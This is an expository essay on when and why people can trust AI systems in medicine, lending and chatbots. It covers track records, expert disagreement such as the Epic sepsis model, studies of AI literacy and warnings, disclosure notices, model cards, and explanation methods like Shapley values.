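With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, this comes to about 27 tries, and with only one shared concept, 150. Every try takes time, and failures usually make it look less likely that the two sides share much. If they start with no idea how much they share, the first try has a one-in-two chance of working, and after one failure the next has about a one-in-three chance. If the time for another try is worth more than a third of what the explanation is worth, they should give up at that point, even though they may have plenty in common.

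The listener then has to reject the output or trust it. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute, because people who accept a result without an explanation cannot adapt it to new cases. However, the word "inevitable" in their title is too strong. Their explainer does not know which concepts the listener knows, whereas a good teacher asks. The time available also varies, from the ten minutes a doctor may have with a patient to the months a hospital can spend choosing a system for the next five years. Truong and colleagues are still right to advise developers to build verifiable track records in particular domains, like the one calculators have in arithmetic.

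### A tested record

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a theory of how a track record can justify trust in computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. In *computational reliabilism*, the process is the computer program, and researchers are justified in believing its results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if they cannot follow how it produces them.

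Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want reasons to believe it is, and they name four sources. Developers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also build a different model of the same thing and see whether the results agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher. Developers can draw on the history of similar programs that worked or failed. Finally, they can ask experts, whose opinion is weak evidence on its own because experts have their quirks.

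In medicine, this means dose-AI's reliability justifies the doctor in believing the dose is right. Durán and Jongsma stress that she needs more than that before she acts. Suppose a program reliably predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors may both believe the prediction, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

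Medicine has long accepted treatments on their record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. But relying on plausible theories has led to harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually found that smaller operations worked as well.

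Some writers conclude that patients are better off with an accurate black box than with a less accurate system that people can understand, and call the opposite preference a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that preferring the accurate black box could also lead to deaths, because patients benefit from a system only if doctors interpret its output well.

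The comparison with drugs has limits. As Véliz and colleagues note, aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they take in new information. Regulators also normally approve a drug only after trials that track patients' outcomes, whereas developers test many AI systems only on stored data. People who defend black-box AI systems by comparing them to aspirin should therefore ask for the same kind of trial.

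### What an average leaves out

A program with a good record may become less accurate when the population changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine a district where a toxic factory causes aggressive cancers. A program correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from that district as serious. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program may go on rating cancers from the district as more serious than they are. Some patients then have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. This is hard to notice, because nobody can tell that a tumour was harmless once it has been removed. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

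A program can also become less dependable without making any new kind of error. Suppose it flags 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 20% of patients are sick, 69% of the people it flags are sick. If the hospital then uses it to screen the general public, of whom 1% are sick, only 8% of the people it flags are sick.

Showing that disasters are rare takes a very long record. If a system has had no failures in *n* independent cases, statisticians put its highest plausible failure rate at roughly 3/*n*. So 300 safe doses are compatible with one dangerous dose in a hundred. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 safe doses in a row, all for patients like its own.

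Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local doctors thought best. Durán also argues that accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people. Given one photo from each group, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time. Durán says this gives no reason to believe that anybody is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not account for. Durán holds that a reliable system must also be connected to established science and hold up under debate among scientists.

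Understanding a system and testing it are less separate than people in the debate suggest. The face classifier may show only that its test was bad, but someone had to ask what the network might be picking up on before anyone could tell what its score measured. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that in the sample photos Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seemed to be smiling faintly and the criminals frowning.

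Durán's additions make the theory more plausible but harder to use, because it doesn't specify how much weight a hospital should give each kind of evidence. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that users can add and rank indicators of reliability, which leaves users with the difficult task of deciding how much each one counts.

A record also does little for someone the system has wronged. The refused loan applicant may learn that the model is right about 95% of applicants, but that doesn't tell her whether she is one of the other 5%, or what to dispute. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, however accurate the model is. A reliabilist could reply that the record justifies the lender's belief that she would default, and that what the lender owes her is a separate moral question. A reliabilist who says this is being consistent, but concedes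 that a record can't be the only basis for decisions people have a right to contest.

### Trusting the people who check

Most people will never read a validation study, but Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that laypeople can still rationally believe what experts tell them. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence, and he had thousands of similar beliefs. Nobody has the time or the ability to check them all, but a layperson can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because people who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

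A patient could ask other doctors about her cardiologist, but she would then depend on them too. This only lengthens the chain of trust, which Hardwig insists must end with somebody who has the evidence. He also holds that the layperson's own reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, a thesis Almassi rejects in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. The requirement about the end of the chain matters more for AI. A patient trusts her doctor, who trusts the hospital's purchasing committee, which trusts a regulator, which has read the vendor's test results. If the system is opaque, nobody in this chain knows why it gives the outputs it does, so somebody needs to know how well it performs. Confidence in institutions can pass on a good record or a good explanation, but it is no substitute when both are missing.

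The people in the chain may also have the wrong incentives. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that few pilots had heard of repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee, often because the industry has most of the expertise. Defenders of institutions can reply that the solution is to improve them, by publishing results and using checkers whom the vendor does not pay. But a patient usually can't tell whether her hospital relies on independent checkers or publishes their results.

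### When experts disagree

Deferring to experts is harder when they contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could rationally choose between two such experts and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

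Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76 to 83%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A hospital manager with no training in statistics may have to decide whom to believe.

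Although she can't judge the technical arguments, such as those about exactly when sepsis begins, she can see whether each side answers the other's points. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but it is a weak one, since some people are better at debating.

The *agreement* of hundreds of hospitals looks impressive, but Goldman warned against counting heads. If one expert already supports a claim *H*, the support of a second should multiply the novice's odds on *H* by

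P(second agrees | first agrees, *H* true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, *H* false)

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, they will agree whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement doesn't change the odds that it is true. Similarly, a hospital's decision to install the model adds a lot of evidence if the hospital tested the model itself, but none if it relied on Epic's recommendation.

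The Michigan team does better on *third parties*, because its study passed peer review at a leading medical journal. It also does better on *interests*, because Epic was selling the model. Academics have interests too, since a striking failure is easier to publish than a dull success, but theirs were probably weaker than Epic's.

On *track records*, Goldman observed that novices can sometimes check claims they could never have worked out themselves. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Sepsis predictions can be checked in a similar way, because the hospital's own doctors will find out within days who developed it. The manager can run the model for three months without showing anyone its alerts, then compare them with the cases the doctors found. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals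 train it on their own data before using it on patients.

Epic's model was a fairly simple statistical formula that the company's engineers could read. If it had been a large neural network, nobody on either side could have explained its alerts, and some of Goldman's evidence would have been weaker. Arguments about why the model should work would be mostly guesses. Credentials would show that someone understands neural networks in general, not this one. Agreement among experts would often be less independent, because people who can't look inside a model tend to rely on the same few published tests. Experts' interests would matter more, since fewer people could catch a false claim.

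Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard, there may be no experts on why a large network gave a particular output, but there are experts on how often it is wrong and for which patients, so the manager should ask them about that. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that laypeople can settle such disputes at all, and this doubt is reasonable for questions whose answer never becomes visible. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

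### Whether people can trust a machine

Some philosophers would say that everything so far has been about reliance rather than trust, because people can trust only other people. Annette Baier (1986) distinguished the two by how people react to failure: someone who trusted may feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied is disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but he would not have betrayed them by skipping it. In 2020, Joshua Hatherley argued that AI systems in medicine can be reliable but not trustworthy, because they lack the motives that trust between people depends on. He worried that patients who have to rely on these systems will trust their care less.

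Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò (2021) replied that this view models all trust on trust between people. On their account, a doctor trusts a medical AI if she relies on it with little monitoring, which requires no goodwill from the software. C. Thi Nguyen (2022) similarly describes trust as relying on something without questioning it. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and may even feel betrayed if it snaps.

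The way people ordinarily use the word "trust" seems to favour the critics. Inie showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of imaginary AI systems and asked which they would be more likely to trust. Participants wrote almost 3,000 explanations of their choices. But the survey supplied the word "trust", so this is weak evidence about what people mean by it.

Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means, and Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude already covers machines. But Hatherley's side is right on the practical point that only people and organisations can owe a patient an explanation, apologise to her or compensate her. If dose-AI poisons a patient, its excellent record doesn't help her, and she needs a hospital that accepts responsibility.

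### Matching the ground to the decision

If test data are plentiful and come from similar cases, a system's track record is usually the best basis for trust, because it directly measures the performance people depend on. People with a right to contest a decision that affects them also need the reasons for it. Those who can judge neither the record nor the reasons have to rely on institutions, and should find out who among those vouching for the system has seen the evidence. When harm would be irreversible, it is safer to base trust on more than one of these, since a flaw that testing misses may be obvious to someone who reads the reasons.

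| Decision | Stakes and reversibility | Test data | What trust should rest on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting a song or drafting an email | Low, easy to undo | The user sees every result | The user's own experience |
| Looking for fractures in X-rays | High, but a second reading can correct many errors | Plentiful | A record from the hospital's own patients, which it keeps updating |
| Refusing a loan | High for the applicant, but an appeal can reverse it | Incomplete, because refused applicants never get to repay | Reasons she can dispute, and a person who can overturn the decision |
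| Setting a chemotherapy dose | Very high, often irreversible | Trials can provide them | A record from trials, and a pharmacist who checks each dose |
| Responding to a new epidemic | Very high, often irreversible | Scarce | Reasons that independent experts can examine; without them, people should not rely on the system |

The table assumes that a person checks the output before it is acted on. A system that acts by itself needs stronger grounds for trust, because nobody is there to catch an occasional absurd result. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against requiring explanations in medicine, and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

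## Telling people how a system works and where it fails

A hospital with good reason to trust an AI system still has to decide what to tell its patients and staff about it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups for a prediction, and between 64% and 74% of each group expected people who learn more about AI to want to use it more. They also asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

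### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

Tully and colleagues mostly found the opposite. In six of their seven studies, they tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and compared the scores with how much people used AI or wanted to. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test, saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing, and rated how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a program like it, from nothing to the whole text, handed in unchanged. Students with lower scores would have left more to it.

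In another study, 1,006 adults chosen to resemble the US population rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a human or an AI for five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or suggesting what to do on a date. Each extra right answer on the test was associated with a preference 0.1 points closer to the human, so a person with 18 right answers would be about half a point closer than a person with 13.

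Test scores are a poor guide to what any one person wants. The published statistics imply that scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in preferences in that study, and for 0.5% in a study that asked 1,000 people about AI products in general. The researchers compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI in those where more people had AI skills. But countries with many AI specialists also tend to be richer, and the link shrank by 40% when the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

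Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. People with low scores agreed more often that AI "seems like wizardry", but they also rated it as less capable than people with high scores did, and they feared it more. Wanting to use AI is therefore different from trusting it, and someone may enjoy a chatbot's love poem without depending on the chatbot for anything important.

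In the last of the seven studies, people with low scores were again keener on AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities such as emotions or a sense of humour, but people with high scores were keener on it for tasks that seem to require only things like logic and calculation. This could mean that people who know more about AI are better at judging where to use it. However, the researchers did not measure how well AI does these tasks, and it may do well at some that seem distinctly human.

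Participants in these studies learned nothing about AI between measurements, so the studies can't show that a course on AI would make people less interested in it. Tully and colleagues still warn companies that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, and suggest marketing it to people who know less. That may help sell a product, but it would attract the customers least prepared to notice the AI's mistakes.

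Other evidence links knowledge to slightly more trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) cites an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In the survey's statistical model, AI literacy, training and confidence in one's own skills had a small combined positive effect on trust (0.11). Confidence in the organisations that develop AI and in the rules that govern it had a much larger effect (0.62). Danish surveys, however, found that literacy rose up to late 2025 while trust stayed flat. Another Danish project found that people who understood AI better were more critical of what it produced.

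### Self-rated and tested knowledge

These results differ partly because researchers measure different things. The KPMG model uses people's confidence in their own skills, while Tully and colleagues count right answers. Daily users in the Rutgers survey claimed far more understanding than their scores supported. People who like AI also tend to use it more. A self-rating therefore partly measures use and enthusiasm, and could correlate with trust even if knowledge had no effect.

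A test avoids this problem but measures only what its questions cover. For three of their studies, Tully and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write the questions, one for each of 17 skills that earlier researchers had listed as the core of AI literacy. Someone could do well on such a test and still not expect a chatbot to invent a court ruling.

Self-rated knowledge may not protect people from relying on AI too much. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) had 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and a chatbot then argued against this. Most of the people who had first approved the money changed their minds. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher had less trust in the chatbot's competence, yet they were more likely to follow it. The researchers designed the case so that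 neither side was right, so following the chatbot was not necessarily a mistake. But an employer can't assume that staff who say they understand AI very well will be the careful ones.

School lessons can also leave pupils more familiar with AI than knowledgeable about it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite a review of 126 classroom activities on machine learning. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, pupils only used a model without seeing it, pressed buttons or applied a finished model. Haritz and colleagues propose that pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the decision tree they used, and only then program it. They argue that this would help pupils judge when to trust a system, but they have not tested it.

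### Understanding the doctor and the algorithm

People who object that they can't see how a medical algorithm decides often assume they know how a doctor decides. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested this with the method Rozenblit and Keil had used for zips and flush toilets. They told some participants that a dermatologist would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and others that an algorithm would. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how the doctor or algorithm did this, before and after writing down the steps.

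Cadario (2020), a poster on an earlier version of the research, gives the averages. People's ratings of how well they understood the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 after they tried to explain the steps. Their ratings for the algorithm fell from 3.99 to 3.83, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People had overestimated how well they understood the doctor and were more realistic about the algorithm.

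Writing down the steps made people less sure that they understood doctors, but the researchers did not test whether it made anyone more willing to use the algorithm. They tested willingness in a different exercise, by showing people a single diagram of how the doctor or algorithm assesses a mole. One such diagram, described in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), covered the mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter.

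The researchers ran this experiment twice with different diagrams. In one version, people who had not seen the diagram rated their willingness to use the algorithm at 4.61 out of 7, and people who had seen it rated it at 5.31, nearly the same as for the doctor (5.32). In the other version, the diagram raised willingness from 4.66 to 5.49, but about half the gap between algorithm and doctor remained. Neither diagram made people less willing to use the doctor.

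The researchers also placed two Google ads for a real skin cancer app. One stated only that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Of the people who saw the shorter ad, 3.29% clicked on it, compared with 6.36% for the longer one.

If an algorithm is better than the available doctors, patients benefit when a diagram makes them more willing to use it. But the diagrams did not show how often the algorithm misses a cancer, and the same picture could describe a bad algorithm equally well. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the extra trust is unwarranted because it does not depend on how good the algorithm is. People who had seen a diagram rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.7 or 5.9 out of 7, higher than the inflated rating for doctors. Nobody then asked them to write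 down the algorithm's steps, which might have lowered that rating too.

Longoni worked on both this research and the studies that found people who knew more about AI were less keen on it. The two results are compatible because a diagram can make people feel they understand an algorithm without teaching them much about it. People may also see comparing moles as a job for logic and measurement, and Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were keener on it for such tasks.

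### Four warnings about health answers

Chatbot makers usually warn people with one line, such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this line with four longer warnings. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and main analyses in advance. They recruited 540 US adults through an online research platform and excluded 40 who failed an attention check.

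A control group of 116 people saw only the one-line disclaimer at the bottom of a simulated chatbot window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and showed a chatbot's flawed reply to a health question, with a note explaining the flaw. In one example, someone asks how to prepare for starting a family with their partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

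The researchers created four versions of the cards in a 2×2 design. The risks came either from a general list for language models or from a list specific to health. Half of the versions began with cards on how language models work, for example that they generate text by probability and that it is hard to trace where a statement came from. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of the health-specific wording separately from the effect of explaining how the models work.

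All 500 participants then clicked through the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The replies were unedited answers from ChatGPT. Afterwards they answered 11 questions about their trust in AI for health information, and one about how confident they were in deciding when to use it. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

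| Comparison | Trust | Confidence in deciding when to use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the four warnings, compared with the disclaimer | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health-specific risks, compared with general ones | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| With an explanation of the mechanism, compared with none | −0.21 (borderline) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the warnings (*d* = −0.45). With a difference of that size, a random person who had read a warning would be less trusting than a random person who had read the disclaimer about 62% of the time. Warnings about health-specific risks lowered trust further, even though the general cards also used health conversations as examples.

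Zhou and colleagues predicted that the warnings would make people more confident in deciding when to use AI. But average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the warnings, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that correcting people's trust is not enough to help them decide when to rely on a chatbot.

This is probably right, but the experiment can't show whether anyone's decisions got better or worse, because it measured only confidence. It also can't show that lower trust was more accurate, because nobody had established how good ChatGPT's health answers were, and the cards showed only bad ones. People who see only failures will probably trust a system less, however rarely it fails. The control group had no cards to read, so part of the difference may come from spending several minutes thinking about risk.

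The results also depended on how well participants had answered two questions about language models before the warnings. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with the lowest scores trusted AI most and were most confident about when to use it. The warnings lowered their trust most, bringing it closer to that of people with high scores. The warnings raised confidence only among people with high scores. Participants' self-rated familiarity with AI made no detectable difference, so self-rated and tested knowledge again led to different findings.

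The researchers ran at least ten such comparisons, and with that many, some can look significant by luck. The link between knowledge and confidence (*p* = 0.001) remains significant after a standard correction for this, but the link between knowledge and trust (*p* = 0.033) does not. People with low scores did not become more confident, which is not obviously bad, because they had started out the most confident while knowing the least. A good warning might well have made them less sure of themselves.

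The cards on how language models work had no clear effect, but a video did better in another experiment. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text. In a study of 604 people who looked up factual information, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

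This is closer to better judgement than to a general fall in trust, because the video made people more careful about a kind of answer that warranted care. But it helped with mistakes that are noticeable without knowing the subject. An invented drug dose usually appears in a consistent paragraph, so a reader who doesn't know the subject could easily miss it.

### Disclosing that AI was used

Some notices state only that someone used AI and leave out the system's weaknesses. The European Union's AI Act requires such disclosure in some situations. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted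 firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who like technology, but it did not disappear. Hiding AI use is also risky, because people were trusted even less when someone else revealed it.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. People saw the person's way of working as less typical, the person as less committed to the job, and the work as less authentic. Using AI may seem more typical as more people use it at work, but the researchers don't know whether the loss of trust will also fade.

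The second concern may be justified. A professor who says "I used AI to grade your essays" may have checked every grade or may not have opened any of the essays. Students can't tell which, so they trust careful and careless professors less. The careful professor then has a reason to say nothing next time, but could instead also tell students who checked the grades and how to appeal.

More detail does not necessarily restore trust, however. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles that carried a detailed notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or no notice. Readers trusted articles with the one-line notice about as much as those with none. The detailed notice lowered their trust but also led them to check the articles' sources more often. A publisher who looked only at trust would choose the one-line notice, but the detailed one may be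 better for a reader who might otherwise believe a false story.

### Labels, certificates and model cards

A trust label or certificate shows that someone has judged a system to be good. Zhou and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on both. Labels increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it, but the effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Certificates raised people's trust before they had used the system and made them less vigilant, but these effects depended on how well the system then worked for them.

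Being less vigilant saves users time if the system is nearly always right, but they will miss more of the mistakes it does make. A certificate also covers only what the certifier tested. A company might earn one for storing patients' data securely, and patients might take it to mean that the medical advice is sound. Certifiers should therefore state on the label what they tested and on whom. Even then, the label is useful only if the test was thorough, which a patient can't judge.

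In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents in which developers describe what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it should not be used. The cards are meant for people who can judge such details. Many developers now publish them, but often without filling in the most useful section, which covers bias, risks and limitations. According to an analysis that Zhou and colleagues cite, only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had that section filled in.

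In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and found a moderate rise in downloads. The rise suggests that the cards attracted attention, but it does not show that people chose models better suited to their purpose. Patients are unlikely to read a model card, but a hospital's purchasing committee can, and if the section on limitations is empty, it can refuse to buy until the vendor fills it in.

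### Writing a notice

Health-specific warnings had a stronger effect than general ones, so a notice should name the task and the mistake to expect. It should also tell people what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers, which found that warnings that use fear work better if they also explain how to respond to the danger. Many participants in their own experiment wrote that they would now check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how.

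A chatbot could therefore display a warning like this next to an answer about a medicine: "This dose may be wrong, even if the answer sounds certain. Compare it with the leaflet in the packet or ask a pharmacist before you take it." The warning takes little longer to read than a general disclaimer and appears when the person needs it. A link can lead to an explanation of how the chatbot composes its answers, for people who want to know why a wrong dose would sound certain.

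If a system does only one job, its owner can often tell people how frequently it is wrong. The clinic described earlier, where 69% of the people flagged by a program are sick, could write to everyone it flags: "Of every 100 people this program flags here, about 31 turn out to be healthy. A doctor will examine you before anyone decides on treatment." Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can give a reliable figure for how often a general chatbot causes harm, because people ask it about anything. They are right about harm, but the chatbot's maker can still measure how many of, say, 1,000 common questions about doses it gets wrong, and publish the result.

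The writer should test the notice on a few people before using it, because examples can mislead. One participant in the health experiment saw an example about privacy and concluded that AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Another took a chatbot's mention of a user's age as proof that it was secretly collecting data. If the notice gives people new false beliefs, the writer has to revise it, even if it makes them more cautious.

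The most direct way to test whether a notice improves judgement is to show people a mix of right and wrong answers and record which they accept. Suppose that without a notice, people accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Notice A makes them more suspicious of all answers, while notice B makes them more suspicious mainly of wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of all answers that people judge correctly.

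| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct choices if the system is right half the time | Correct choices if the system is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Notice A | 70% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Notice B | 88% | 35% | 77% | 86% |

A survey would show that both notices lowered trust. But notice A did not help people with the poor system, and it made their choices much worse with the good one because they rejected so many right answers. General suspicion does more harm the better the system is, so a warning that was harmless a few years ago may do harm now.

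When the right answers are hard to establish, as with many health questions, researchers can look for less direct signs of a notice like A. Trust may fall just as much for tasks the notice doesn't cover, or when researchers attach the same notice to a better system. People may say they will be careful but be unable to name a kind of answer they would check. They may also become less sure of everything, including the choices they get right.

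The health experiment gave mixed results on such signs. The warnings lowered every part of trust the researchers measured, from belief in the chatbot's competence to willingness to give it one's name and address. But compared with ordinary web search, AI became less attractive mainly for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition such as arthritis, and hardly less attractive for advice on a healthy lifestyle. It also lost almost none of its appeal as company for lonely people. The warnings may have done too little there, since people have linked chatbots to suicides.

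## Choosing an explanation for a single decision

A notice can tell loan applicants how often a model is wrong, but a refused applicant wants to know what happened in her own case. The lender can explain its decision in several ways, and the best one depends on what she wants to do with the explanation. Besold and Uckelman illustrate this with the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson, the answer is that it reflects light of certain wavelengths. For police looking for a blue car with the same number plate, the answer is that somebody repainted it. The applicant may want to find a mistake in her data, get the loan next year, or learn whether the lender discriminated against her. The model's developers want to find its faults, and a regulator wants to know whether the lender is obeying the law.

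The lender's model in the earlier example had 500 trees, too many to work through by hand. Suppose instead that the model uses only two facts: whether an applicant earns at least €2,000 a month, and whether she is behind on payments. It gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 62 or more. The applicant earns €1,800, is behind on payments, and scores 25.

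### A model that people can read

An interpretable model is one that people can read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. If it uses only two facts, the whole model fits in a table.

| | Not in arrears | In arrears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earns €2,000 or more | 71 | 65 |
| Earns less than €2,000 | 55 | 25 |

The applicant can see that a higher income would have got her the loan, and that paying off her arrears would not have been enough. A developer might ask why low earners lose 30 points for arrears and higher earners only 6. A regulator can check every decision the model could make.

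With 30 yes-or-no facts, the table would need more than a billion cells. Developers keep larger models readable by restricting their form. A short list of rules or a small decision tree could reproduce this table, but a scorecard couldn't, because its points are fixed and the effect of arrears here depends on income.

Now suppose the lender has bought a black box that produces the same four scores, but nobody has seen the table. Staff can only enter applications and record the scores, so they need another way to explain a refusal.

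### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint winnings among its players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to machine learning.

The calculation starts from the average applicant and adds the facts about this applicant one at a time. Suppose that half of all applicants earn less than €2,000, that one in six is in arrears, and that income and arrears are unrelated.

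- With nothing known about her, the best guess is the average score of all applicants, 60.
- With only her income known, it is the average for people who earn less than €2,000, 50.
- With only her arrears known, it is the average for people in arrears, 45.
- With both known, it is her actual score, 25.

If her income comes first, it lowers the score from 60 to 50, and her arrears then lower it from 50 to 25. If her arrears come first, they lower it from 60 to 45, and her income then lowers it from 45 to 25. Neither order is more correct, so the method averages them:

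income: (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15

arrears: (−15 − 25) / 2 = −20

The two contributions add up to −35, which is exactly the difference between her score and the average. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any group of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when only those inputs are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With 30 inputs there are over 500 million such groups for each input, so programs use shortcuts that work for certain kinds of model, or try a random sample of orders. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that two runs with different random samples can produce different lists of important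 inputs for the same applicant.

Shapley proved that his method is the only way of sharing that satisfies a few reasonable conditions, for example that players who always contribute equally get equal shares. But his proof does not determine whom the lender should compare her with. Suppose the lender compares her with someone who earns over €2,000 and has no arrears, and so scores 71. Her income alone would lower the score to 55, her arrears alone to 65, and both together to 25. The same calculation now gives −28 for income and −18 for arrears, so income has become the main reason for the refusal.

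Both results are correct, and a lender could choose whichever suits it. The official commentary on US credit rules allows a similar choice. A lender may pick its reasons by comparing an applicant's points with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed.

The lender also has to decide how to fill in the facts that the calculation treats as unknown. This makes no difference in the example, because income and arrears are unrelated. In real data, low earners may be in arrears more often, and some versions of the method account for this. If an input that the model never uses is correlated with one it does use, those versions can give the unused input a share. The applicant might then read that her "employment stability" counted against her when the model had ignored it, which is Martens and colleagues' example of an unfaithful explanation.

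### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The applicant's explanation might read, "If you had earned €2,000 a month instead of €1,800, you would have scored 65 and we would have accepted you."

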